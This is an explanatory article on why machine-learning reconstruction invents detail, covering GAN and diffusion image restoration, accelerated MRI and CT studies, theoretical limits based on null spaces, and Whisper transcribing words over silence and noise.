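A generative adversarial network, or GAN, discourages blur by adding a second network to the training. The generator produces the reconstruction, while the discriminator learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, used a GAN to enlarge CT scans, X-ray images of slices through the body, after shrinking them by a factor of four. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration. Their training minimised the average of

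‖x − G(y)‖² − 0.001 × log D(G(y))

where G(y) is the generator's output and D(G(y)) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to its being real. The first term is the squared error. The second grows as the output becomes easier to recognise as a reconstruction. In the pixel example, real pixels are never grey, so a grey pixel gives the reconstruction away and the second term pushes the output towards 0 or 10.

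The discriminator receives only the picture, not the recording it came from, so it can penalise values that never occur in real scenes but cannot penalise a realistic value for being wrong. Only the squared error does that, and when the recording makes 0 and 10 equally likely for a pixel, both guesses have the same average squared error. This generator also has no random input, so running it again on the same recording returns the same picture and would not reveal that the other value was equally likely.

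In one of Kc and colleagues' enlarged scans, a single loop of bowel appeared as two. In another, fat had the brightness of air, which could mislead radiologists, who learn to look for even small amounts of air where it does not belong.

*PULSE* (2020), by Menon, Damian and colleagues, presented a program that enlarged portraits from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, or 4,096 new pixels for each old one. It used a GAN generator that produced realistic faces from random numbers, and searched among these faces for one that would match the small portrait when shrunk. In June 2020, in an early public example of the problem, a Twitter user gave it a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. Many other faces would also have matched the small portrait. Which one the program returned depended on the search and on the generator, which had learned from mostly white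 faces.

### Drawing a sample with a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to images in many small steps until only noise is left, and teach a network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one at any step. Running the steps in reverse from fresh noise produces a new image that resembles the training images. This image is a sample from the prior, P(x), and does not depend on any recording.

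Diffusion posterior sampling, which Chung, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, brings in the recording while the image is forming. If x_t is the image at noise level t, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with an image of pure random noise.
2. Have the network estimate the clean image, x̂, from the current noisy image x_t.
3. Take one ordinary denoising step, which moves the image towards x̂ and adds a little fresh noise.
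4. Put x̂ through the forward model and compare the result, f(x̂), with the actual recording y.
5. Adjust the new image slightly in the direction that reduces ‖y − f(x̂)‖².
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, often about a thousand times, until no noise is left.

These steps follow from Bayes' rule. Its logarithm turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum, so the direction in which the posterior rises fastest is also a sum:

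∇ log P(x_t | y) = ∇ log P(x_t) + ∇ log P(y | x_t)

Step 3 supplies the prior term, and steps 4 and 5 supply the likelihood term. The result only approximates the posterior, because step 4 uses a single estimate of the clean image instead of averaging over every clean image that could have led to x_t.

The recording affects the image only through the comparison of f(x̂) with y. If a change to the image leaves f(x̂) the same, the comparison cannot correct it, and the detail comes from the prior and the random noise. If the sensor is dead, step 5 has no effect, and the program produces a realistic scene that does not depend on the recording.

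For the pixel that could be 0 or 10, an ideal sampler returns each value in half of its runs. Its output looks sharp but is wrong half the time. The squared error is 0 when it is right and 100 when it is wrong, so the mean is 50, twice the grey pixel's error of 25. An ideal sampler's mean squared error is always twice the lowest that regression can reach. That minimum is the posterior variance, and the sampler doubles it because, given the recording, the true scene and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances.

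In the rare white spot example, the sampler would draw a spot in about 100 of the 10,000 scans. On average, one of those would belong to a patient who has the spot. The other 99 would be false alarms, and 99 real spots would be missing. Regression would miss all 100 real spots but would add no false ones.

One advantage of a sampler over a GAN without random input is that the user can run it again and see what changes. Iagaru and colleagues drew 11 reconstructions of one low-resolution satellite image from a diffusion model that enlarges such images fourfold. They found that the reconstructions could contain a variety of details, all different from the true scene. In one example, replacing intact buildings with buildings in poor condition changed the low-resolution image so little that no method could have recovered their true state. But when they tried to hide a group of houses in the same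 way, they could only blur them. The houses affected the low-resolution image enough that any reconstruction consistent with it would show something similar there. A user who draws only one sample cannot tell these two cases apart.

### The price of a realistic picture

Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018) that, past a certain point, a reconstruction method can make its outputs more realistic only by making them less accurate. An accurate method has low distortion, which is the average difference between its outputs and the true scenes. They define realism by comparing all of the outputs, as a group, with real images as a group. It can be measured by how often an ideal observer could correctly tell whether an image was real or reconstructed, if both were equally likely.

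For the undecided pixel, always returning grey gives an error of 25, and the observer is right every time. Returning random samples gives an error of 50, and the observer can only guess. A program that returns grey half the time and a random sample otherwise has an error of 37.5, and the observer is right 75 per cent of the time. No other program could do better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

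*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier result that perfect realism lowers peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of image accuracy, by at most 3 dB. That corresponds to doubling the squared error. The increase in error can be much smaller if the recording is informative. Suppose black is 0 and white is 10, and half the recordings favour white by nine to one while the other half favour black by nine to one. Regression returns 9 or 1, with a mean squared error of 9. A program that always picks the likelier value has an error of 10, and its outputs are half black and half white, just like real pixels. Posterior sampling is also realistic in this sense, but its error is 18.

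Cohen and colleagues set a stricter standard. They require the outputs for each separate recording to match the posterior for that recording, which rules out always picking the likelier value. They are also concerned with uncertainty instead of distortion, and define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as

U = exp(2h / d) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy of the scene given the recording, a measure of how spread out the possible scenes are, and d is the number of values in the image. For a single value with a bell-shaped posterior, U is simply the variance. They then calculate the smallest possible spread of a method's error at each level of realism, and prove that it rises from U to at least 2U as realism becomes perfect.

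The tradeoff is harsher for large images. Cohen and colleagues derive a formula using one measure of the mismatch between outputs and posterior. With a mismatch of 0.1, the minimum falls from 2U to 1.40U for an image with a single value, but only to 1.91U for an image with 100 values.

Their definition measures how much the error varies for a given recording, so a program that always returns the same picture for the same recording has an uncertainty of exactly U, even if the picture is badly wrong. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how often a GAN without random input will mislead its users. Cohen and colleagues also compared programs that fill in blanked-out parts of photographs. The programs with more realistic output produced more hallucination and more distortion.

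### Invented detail in medical scans

MRI scanners collect measurements one after another while the patient lies still, so there is a strong incentive to collect fewer and fill in the rest. In *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, Haller et al. (2025) report that the benefits of accelerated scanning include shorter waiting lists and fewer motion artefacts. They also warn that lesions can appear or disappear at very high acceleration.

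Researchers knew about the reliability problem before these products became widespread. AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions* describes a 2020 study, led by Anders Hansen and Ben Adcock, that tested six MRI and CT reconstruction networks. Tiny changes to the input produced many kinds of artefact. When the team added small structures to the scans, five of the six networks blurred or removed them.

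Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (2026) evaluated Deep Resolve Boost on brain scans. According to a passage from the study quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, the accelerated scans were of good or fair quality in 94.5 per cent of cases, and 95.7 per cent of the sequences (separate series of images) were at least as good as the standard ones. Yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the grey matter deep in the brain. Anatomical boundaries were also less clear in several important regions, including the hippocampus.

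The 84.8 per cent figure is the share of sequences with any new artefact, however small or obvious, so it does not measure the rate of hallucinations or wrong diagnoses. Some artefacts do resemble disease, including the false temporal-lobe marks from this study that Iagaru and colleagues reproduce. *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI*, a report from Bern University Hospital, describes another case. The same product cut a hip scan from 3 minutes 3 seconds to 2 minutes 3 seconds, but the faster image showed damaged cartilage in a joint that looked intact on the standard image.

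Kc and colleagues developed a method called scanning Fourier ring correlation, or sFRC, to find such errors automatically. It compares a reconstruction with a reference image made from complete data, one small patch at a time. A Fourier transform splits each patch into patterns ranging from coarse to fine. For the patterns of each fineness q, the method computes the correlation between the two patches:

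FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier components of the two patches and the star marks a complex conjugate. The correlation is 1 if the patterns match perfectly. It normally falls as the patterns become finer, because noise makes up more of the fine detail. The method records how fine the patterns are when the correlation drops below a set level, and flags the patch if they are still too coarse. Kc and colleagues decided what counts as too coarse using patches in which people or a mathematical analysis had already located hallucinations.

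The U-Net was trained on scans of adults. The method was then tested on four MRI images of children's brains, divided into 196 patches.

| Reconstruction method | Share of measurements used | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Practically all | 2 (1%) |
| Standard | Half | 22 (11%) |
| Standard | A third | 60 (31%) |
| U-Net | A third | 43 (22%) |
| Hand-designed prior | A third | 42 (21%) |

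With a third of the measurements, the U-Net had fewer flagged patches than the standard method, but about twice as many as the standard method had with half the measurements. Its learned prior made up for only some of the missing data. The conventional method in the last row, which uses a hand-designed prior, did about as well as the U-Net, so the problem is not specific to machine learning.

On CT scans, sFRC flagged 3.7 per cent of the GAN's patches when the test images were as smooth as its training images, and 6.5 per cent when they were sharper. A more advanced GAN had a higher PSNR on the smooth images (39.9 dB against 36.7 dB), but sFRC flagged slightly more of its patches (4.2 per cent). Kc and colleagues say the increase could reflect either more hallucinations or more false alarms.

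These percentages cover more than realistic invented content, because Kc and colleagues also count lost structures and sFRC also responds to plain blur. It flagged 36.8 per cent of patches from bicubic enlargement, a simple formula that blends neighbouring pixels and has no learned prior from which to invent detail. The results also depend on the settings. In another CT experiment, the method flagged no patches at one threshold and several at a stricter threshold with smaller patches, and a medical officer helped confirm that the flagged areas contained real errors. The evidence is narrow, since the GAN results come from a single patient, whose scans also supplied the examples for setting the threshold. Because sFRC needs a complete reference scan, it can be used to test a product before doctors use it, but they cannot use it to check the images of a patient who has had only the fast scan.

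Results are more favourable in clinical studies that ask radiologists to rate the images. *Accelerating brain T2-weighted imaging using artificial intelligence–assisted compressed sensing* (2025) compared a standard 159-second brain sequence with an accelerated 35-second one in 98 patients. Two observers gave the fast images a median score of 5 with deep learning reconstruction, the same as the standard images, and 4 without it. Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times* reports similar results for knee scans in a study of 170 patients, where six radiologists found that image quality was maintained or improved even though scan time nearly halved.

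Lyo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, tested Deep Resolve, the product family that includes Deep Resolve Boost. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients without knowing which were accelerated. Synapse, a website that summarises medical papers, reports an average overall quality rating of 3.56 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Agreement between the readers was poor, at 0.06 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lyo and colleagues interpret the poor agreement as a sign that the two kinds of scan are equivalent, but it could also mean that the ratings were too inconsistent to detect a difference.

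Image quality ratings are a weak test for hallucination, because a convincing false detail does not make an image look worse. A better test is whether the accelerated scan leads to the same diagnosis. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a study by Altmann and colleagues that comes closer to this test. It had 211 participants, 79 of them with a confirmed stroke. The accelerated and conventional scans were interchangeable on most quality measures, and readers were more confident in their diagnoses with the accelerated ones. This is good evidence for using fast scans to look for strokes, but it can't rule out rarer errors. Even if readers had found all 79 strokes on the accelerated scans, the true miss rate could still be almost 4 per cent.

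## How much invented detail the measurement makes unavoidable

Clinical studies of fast MRI test one product at a time, and a later product might do better. Separate theoretical work gives the smallest error that any reconstruction method, regardless of its training, could have with a given kind of recording. That limit depends on how much two realistic scenes can differ and still produce the same recording.

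### Changes that leave the recording the same

Many forward models are linear, which means that every value in the recording is a weighted sum of values in the scene. Engineers write this as y = Ax + e, where A is a table of the weights. The null space of A contains every change n to a scene that has no effect on the recording:

N(A) = {n : An = 0}

Suppose a sensor measures only the sum of two pixels. Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so the null space, the set of changes the sensor can't detect, consists of all multiples of (1, −1). DL4IA's tutorial *Deep Learning for MRI reconstruction* explains that a shortened MRI scan always misses some changes in this way because it collects fewer measurements than the image has pixels.

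Now suppose the sensor reads 2, with no noise, and only three scenes are realistic: (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Each adds up to 2, so all three belong to the feasible set. The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between any two of its members. Here it is the distance between (0, 2) and (2, 0), which is √(2² + 2²) = 2√2, or about 2.83.

The diameter limits how good any single answer can be. A straight line is the shortest route between two points, so the distances from an answer to (0, 2) and to (2, 0) must add up to at least 2√2. At least one of them must therefore be √2 (about 1.41) or more. The answer (1, 1) achieves this minimum because it is exactly √2 from both. A program that returns (0, 2) is right if the scene is (0, 2) but wrong by 2.83 if the scene is (2, 0).

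In symbols, with F_y for the feasible set of recording y, the diameter is

diam(F_y) = max ‖x − x′‖, over all x and x′ in F_y

The worst-case kernel size ("kernel" is another word for null space) is the largest such diameter over all possible recordings. Iagaru and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that the worst-case error of any reconstruction method is at least half the kernel size. Neither more training nor a larger network can bring the worst-case error below that limit.

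### Limits on convincing answers

The new theorems by Iagaru and colleagues concern methods that return realistic scenes. If such a method is also consistent with the recording, an invented detail d can shift the recording by at most 2ε, where ε is the noise bound. For example, if the noise is at most 0.1 and the true scene is (0, 2), a consistent method could return (2, 0) but not (0, 3), which would shift the recording by 1, more than the 0.2 allowed.

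The size of the invented detail also has a ceiling:

‖d‖ ≤ diam(F_y) ≤ kernel size

The true scene and the program's answer both belong to the feasible set, so they are no further apart than its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members.

Small invented details are unavoidable. If a method is consistent and its answers for a recording all lie within η of one another, where η is any size below half the diameter of the feasible set, then it hallucinates a detail of size η on some scene in that set. The feasible set contains two scenes more than 2η apart, so any answer z is more than η from at least one of them. If that scene is the true one, all the method's answers cluster around z, which is realistic but wrong. A program that returns only one picture per recording always meets the condition that its answers lie within η of one another.

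The same conclusion holds for methods that are too stable, meaning their answers stay within η of one realistic scene whatever the noise. Developers often add noise to training data to make a network less sensitive to it, but Iagaru and colleagues point out that this practice does not protect against hallucination. A network that returns (0, 2) for every reading from 1.9 to 2.1 is very stable but wrong by 2.83 whenever the scene is (2, 0).

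Hallucination is "inevitable" here only in the sense that some scene, with some noise, will produce one. The theorem doesn't establish how often that scene occurs, and it doesn't apply to unrealistic output. If only (0, 2) and (2, 0) were realistic, the theorem wouldn't apply to a program that returned (1, 1), much as regression returns a blur. The program would always be wrong by 1.41, but an expert would recognise its answer as a compromise.

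### Estimating the limit from examples

Nobody can list every realistic brain scan, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a collection of examples. They use two algorithms, the first covering steps 1 to 3 and the second step 4:

1. Put every example scene through the forward model.
2. For each recording of interest, mark the examples whose result lies within the noise bound of it.
3. Compute the distance between any two examples marked for the same recording.
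4. For each recording, take the largest of these distances.

Every method has a worst-case error of at least half the final number for that recording. An expert can also inspect the two most distant examples and judge whether the difference between them matters. If no example fits the recording, the procedure gives no result.

The estimate can be too small but never too large. With only (0, 2) and (1, 1) in the collection, the algorithms would return √2 for the two-pixel sensor instead of 2√2, and with (0, 2) alone they would return zero. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true diameter as the number of random examples grows, if the sampling can reach every part of the set of realistic scenes.

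When the forward model is linear and known, a user can test a single suspicious detail. The user takes a detail such as a cyst from another image, removes the part that would affect the recording, pastes the remainder into the reconstruction and blends the edges. If the result still looks like a realistic scan with a cyst, the recording does not determine whether the patient has one. If removing the measurable part destroys the cyst, a method consistent with the recording could not have missed it. Iagaru and colleagues used this procedure to hide the cyst in the brain scan and to test the houses in the satellite image.

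### Tests on digits, brain scans and satellite images

The digit experiment used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Iagaru and colleagues shrank the images to 12 pixels square and trained three copies of a network to enlarge them, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. For comparison, the most similar shrunken digits were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart. The researchers left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data to see how the networks performed on them.

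The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, and it reconstructed even the three digits it had never seen. Some hallucinations appeared at a noise level of 0.3, and they were more common and more severe at 0.6. In one case the network, which had trained on 9s but not on 4s, reconstructed a 4 as a 9. When Iagaru and colleagues shrank this false 9, added noise in 50 different ways and ran the network on the results, every output was closer to the 9 than to the original 4. The small image evidently held enough information to reconstruct an unfamiliar digit when there was no noise, but adding noise could lead the network to produce a familiar digit instead.

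Without noise, the estimated kernel size was zero, because no two training images shrink to exactly the same small image. This estimate applies only to the 60,000 training images. Shrinking reduces 784 pixel values to 144, so many changes to a digit must leave the small image unchanged, and a larger collection of handwriting might well contain two different digits with the same small version.

This weakness was clearer in brain scans. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 slices and found no two with recordings similar enough for noise to explain the difference. That result would have been falsely reassuring as a safety check, because the same researchers had hidden a cyst.

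They therefore created 2,000 pairs artificially by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, with one from another scan. Excluding unsuitable pairs left 1,686. For each pair, they took the larger of the U-Net's errors on the two images. This error was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, half the distance between the images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. It could also exceed the full distance, which the theory rules out for a complete feasible set but not for a set of only two images.

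The pasted cyst also shows why repeating a reconstruction is a poor way to check it. Iagaru and colleagues added faint noise to the recording in ten different ways. Averaged over the pixels around the cyst, the U-Net's outputs differed from its first, cyst-free reconstruction by at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁵. The image with the cyst differed from that reconstruction by 1.25 × 10⁻³, about 94 times as much. If the patient had this cyst, the network would miss it every time, and the agreement between runs might look like confirmation that there was no cyst.

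The satellite collection held only 179 images, too few for the search to find two whole images with the same low-resolution version, so Iagaru and colleagues cut them into more than 160,000 patches, each covering a square 40 metres across. Many of these patches had close matches. On the most different pair of patches for each recording, the diffusion model's error came close to the theoretical minimum. Iagaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stays near the middle of the feasible set and avoids sharp detail. However, they measured distance by adding up the absolute differences between pixels, and a sharp patch that copied half of the differing pixels from each candidate could reach the same minimum. The result therefore doesn't establish that the output was blurred.

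The search also found matches that are possible but unlikely, such as farmland in the middle of a forest. It compares each patch without its surroundings, so an analyst who saw the whole image might dismiss the estimated worst case.

### Accuracy at the expense of stability

In *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues prove several "no free lunch" theorems, in which a gain in one respect brings a loss in another. The first shows that a method that performs too well on one image can transfer details from it to other images. For example, if the scenes (0, 2) and (2, 0) both give a reading of 2, a program that returns (0, 2) perfectly for the first scene must also return (0, 2) for the second. Its success on the first scene is "too good" because the reading gave no reason to prefer that scene.

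A method that reconstructs two or more images too well can hallucinate or become unstable. Suppose the sensor responds slightly more strongly to the first of two pixels, so its reading is 1.005 times the first plus the second. The scene (0, 2) gives a reading of 2, and (2, 0) gives 2.01. A program can get both right, but only by changing its answer by 2.83 when the reading changes by 0.01. Noise of that size could make it return one scene instead of the other.

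Antun and Colbrook give the general rule in a set of slides. Suppose a continuous method Ψ reconstructs both x and x′ to within η, and the recordings of x and x′ also differ by less than η. Then for every ε of at least η,

L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ε

where L is the largest ratio of a change in the output to a change in the recording, for changes of up to ε around the recording of x. In the example, setting η and ε just above 0.01 gives a ratio of about 280.

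A 2020 study by Antun and colleagues tested six MRI and CT networks and found that tiny changes to the input produced many kinds of artefact. Those results alone might have reflected poor training. But the theorem shows that any continuous method with the same accuracy on two such scenes would be just as sensitive, so better training could remove the instability only by giving up some accuracy.

Gottschling and colleagues also prove that the best compromise between accuracy and stability is generally hard to find, and that for some problems an optimal method may be impossible to construct. They add that ordinary training may encourage hallucination. This makes sense because training rewards a network for reproducing every detail of the training images, whether or not the recordings contain it.

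They also show that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events. If a method's output changes gradually with the recording, a method that makes a mistake on one recording will make nearly the same mistake on every recording close to it, so the mistake doesn't depend on one unlucky value of the noise. The number of patients whose scans lead to such a mistake is a separate question, because it depends on the patients.

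### Finding the part of an error that comes from the prior

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, divide an image into a part that the recording determines and a part in the null space:

x_meas = A⁺Ax and x_null = x − A⁺Ax

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which returns the scene with the smallest sum of squared pixel values among those that best fit the recording. For a reading of 2, it returns (1, 1). The scene (0, 2) therefore splits into (1, 1) + (−1, 1), and (2, 0) into (1, 1) + (1, −1). If a program returns (0, 2) when the truth is (2, 0), the measured parts agree and the entire error of (−2, 2) lies in the null space. Their general definition also assigns to the null space any components recorded too weakly to distinguish from noise.

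One proposal uses two error maps. The first compares the measured part of a reconstruction with A⁺y, the pseudoinverse estimate. A hospital could compute this map for a new patient because it requires only the recording, but it would barely show a hallucination that is consistent with that recording. The second map compares the null-space part, which the sensor doesn't measure, with that of the true scene. It would reveal the hallucination, but it is available only in experiments where the true scene is known.

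Bhadra and colleagues tried the second map on simulated MRI recordings that contained a third of the usual measurements. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that don't learn from training images. On 69 new adult images, the U-Net had the smallest errors in the null space and recovered fine structures that the other methods smoothed away. On 69 images of children with epilepsy, taken on other scanners, the U-Net lost this advantage and produced false structures. In the regions with the largest null-space errors, its images were typically less similar to the truth than those from one of the untrained methods.

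The simulated scanner skipped the same measurements for adults and children, so both groups had the same null space. The groups differed in how well the U-Net's prior fitted them. The kernel size limits how large an invented detail can be, but the actual errors depend heavily on the prior.

The two research groups also define hallucination differently, as the two-pixel sensor shows. Bhadra and colleagues never count the answer (1, 1) as a hallucination, because it has no null-space part and so adds nothing to the recording. Iagaru and colleagues do count it if the true scene is (0, 2), because (1, 1) is also a realistic scene and someone could mistake it for the truth. The second definition seems more useful for a radiologist, since a smooth, healthy-looking region can be as misleading as an invented lesion.

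### Assumptions behind the limit

The abstract of Iagaru and colleagues' paper describes the bounds as depending only on the forward model. The formal definitions also require a noise level and a set of realistic scenes, and the choice of that set can greatly change the result. If an expert can rule out (0, 2), the diameter for the two-pixel sensor falls from 2.83 to 1.41. If any two numbers are allowed, including negative ones, the diameter is infinite. The limit is independent of the reconstruction method, but it depends on a judgement about which scenes are possible, which is a kind of prior.

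This judgement is also all or nothing, so once farmland in a forest counts as realistic, it affects the worst case as much as an ordinary stretch of trees would. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025), by Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, addresses the objection that worst cases may be rare by replacing the largest distance with an average over scenes that share a recording. It proves that no method can have an average error below half of this average. In the two-pixel example, if the three scenes are equally common, the average distance between two different scenes is 4√2/3, or 1.89, and half of that is 0.94. Always answering (1, 1) gives errors of 1.41, 0 and 1.41, which also average 0.94, so no method can have a lower average error.

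Suppose that 98 of every 100 scenes are (1, 1), one is (0, 2) and one is (2, 0). The worst-case limit is still 1.41, but the limit on the average error falls to 0.028. The average is probably the right guide for someone enlarging holiday photographs, but a radiologist is often looking for the two rare scenes, so the low average should not reassure them.

The choice of distance also matters. If 100 pixels in a 320 × 320 scan are wrong by 10 units and the rest are correct, the root-mean-square error is only 0.31 over the whole image but 10 over the affected pixels. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measure distance within a region of interest, which someone has to choose.

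### Getting below the limit

The limit falls only when the feasible set shrinks, and the surest way to shrink it is to measure something new. In the two-pixel example, one reading of the first pixel alone would identify the scene. Measuring the sum a thousand times would reduce the noise but would not distinguish the three scenes, because they all have the same sum. A cleaner recording helps only with details that already had some effect on the sensor. Similarly, extra MRI scanning time does more to reduce hallucination when it is used for measurements that would otherwise have been skipped than when it is used to repeat the same ones.

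Iagaru and colleagues also suggest curating the data to reduce the estimated diameters, which is riskier. Removing unusual examples can never raise the estimate, but it lowers the real danger only if the removed scenes cannot occur.

A program can also return several answers. If it returns all three scenes for a reading of 2, its answers are no longer close together, so the theorem about inevitable hallucination no longer applies. The user also learns that the reading does not determine the scene. Repeated samples from a diffusion model can show this too if they cover the feasible set, but if they miss part of it, their agreement is misleading.

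Iagaru and colleagues score a set of answers by its worst member, so their error measure does not reward reporting every possible scene. If the scene is (0, 2), the full set of three has an error of 2.83, although it contains the truth. The best response by this measure is still (1, 1) alone, which would be exactly right only one time in three if the scenes were equally common.

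## Speech recognition over noise and silence

The correct transcript of a clean recording of an empty room is blank, because the microphone would have picked up any speech. Yet Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, writes words for many such recordings. Unlike a shortened MRI scan, which can leave several answers open, these recordings contain enough information to determine the correct transcript, so better training or filtering could in principle remove the errors. Doing so without also losing faint or unusual speech is hard.

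### How Whisper writes a transcript

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe a system with two main parts. Whisper takes sound in segments of 30 seconds and converts each one into a spectrogram, which records the strength of each pitch from moment to moment. A neural network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into a set of numbers h that represents the sounds. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the rule for the probability of token number i:

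p_i = P(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), h, c)

Here y_1 to y_(i−1) are the tokens so far, and c is a short prompt that sets options such as the language. The simplest procedure adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the calculation until the most probable token is the one that ends the transcript.

Each transcribed word depends on the audio and on the words before it. Suppose that after "thank you for", the training transcripts have "watching" six times as often as "waiting". If clear audio favours "waiting" by 100 to 1, "waiting" is about 17 times as likely overall. If noisy audio favours "waiting" by only 1.5 to 1, "watching" is still four times as likely, and the transcript will contain "watching" even if the speaker said "waiting".

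Radford and colleagues wanted the decoder to use context to resolve ambiguous audio. But an early version also guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many training transcripts included them, even though 30 seconds of speech rarely reveals who is talking. Brief retraining on transcripts without names stopped this.

To leave a silent segment blank, the decoder has to give the end token a higher probability than any word at the first step. Whisper had limited training in this, because Radford and colleagues, who trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, sampled segments without speech less often than the rest. Internet subtitles also contain text that nobody speaks. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that "subtitles by the amara org community" is one of Whisper's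 common hallucinations. A model that outputs this phrase over closing music may be predicting the subtitles quite well, even though it is not transcribing the sound.

A wrong word becomes part of the context for the next one, which can produce loops. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a speaker with an Indian accent read a sentence about someone named Boyd, and Whisper output "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

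### Invented sentences in interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside test of these errors. In the spring of 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 interview segments, each about a sentence long, through Whisper twice. The segments came from 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the person had said.

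About 1.4 per cent of the segments, 187 in all, had confirmed invented text. In one segment, the speaker said only a few words about bread and peanut butter. The first transcript added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second added different cooking instructions. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38 per cent contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. The true rate of invention was probably above 1.4 per cent, because the search missed any invented text that was identical in both transcripts.

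Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from speakers without it. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses explain the difference, since 41 per cent of the average aphasia segment contained no voice, compared with 15 per cent in the other group. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because within the aphasia group, segments with invented text were 42.4 per cent voiceless and those without were 40.6 per cent. Under the researchers' statistical model, an increase in the voiceless share from 15 to 41 per cent raises the odds of invented text by a factor of about 1.3.

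By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated the service. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, they had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not identify recordings on which only the other services fail.

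### Why published error rates differ

For Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, the main test was an empty-input control, with recordings that contain no speech. The results for large-v3, a full-size version of Whisper, were much worse than 1.4 per cent:

| Recording | Clips | Output contains words | Any output at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (faint room noise) | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
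| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

With only 42 silent clips, each clip changes the first figure by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may include singing, so a few of those words could be real.

The last two columns differ because Whisper sometimes writes only a full stop. Researchers disagree about whether to count this, and about whether to count text that Whisper's own filter would discard. The filter, which is part of the standard software, deletes a segment's transcript if the decoder gives a probability above 0.6 that the segment contains no speech. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output as a failure and found that large-v3 failed on 99.97 per cent of the 8,732 short clips of city noise in UrbanSound8K. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala,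 2026) applied the filter first and got 76.08 per cent for the same model and clips. Barański and colleagues counted only output with letters or numbers, and found it for 40.3 per cent of 301,317 files.

The length of a sound also affects how often Whisper invents text. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to a fixed length, Whisper invented text for 52.1 per cent of them at one second, 11.6 per cent at ten seconds and 62.3 per cent at thirty.

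Whisper's measured failure rate depends heavily on the recordings tested. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted two obvious kinds of failure: a token repeated at least six times in a row, and words transcribed where a separate program detected no speech. The rate was 54.70 per cent for AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and 0.41 per cent for GigaSpeech, a collection taken from podcasts and YouTube. GigaSpeech's creators had cut its recordings to the parts where someone is talking, so the second kind of failure could occur in few clips. A developer who tests only on such material could easily conclude that Whisper rarely invents anything.

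### Filters before and after the recogniser

A voice activity detector is a separate model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, so that the recogniser receives only those parts. Barański and colleagues compared two detectors with other remedies. They added noise before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper transcribes correctly, then measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the recogniser adds enough words.

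| Remedy | Noise beside the speech | Noise also over the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping silence | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| Phrase list and loop removal | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Silero, phrase list and loop removal | 6.5% | 9.4% |

A good detector is worth having, but how well it works depends on the kind of noise. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61 per cent of the clips in another collection of everyday sounds, which means much of that noise would still reach the recogniser. A detector can also mistake faint speech for noise and delete it before the recogniser can process it.

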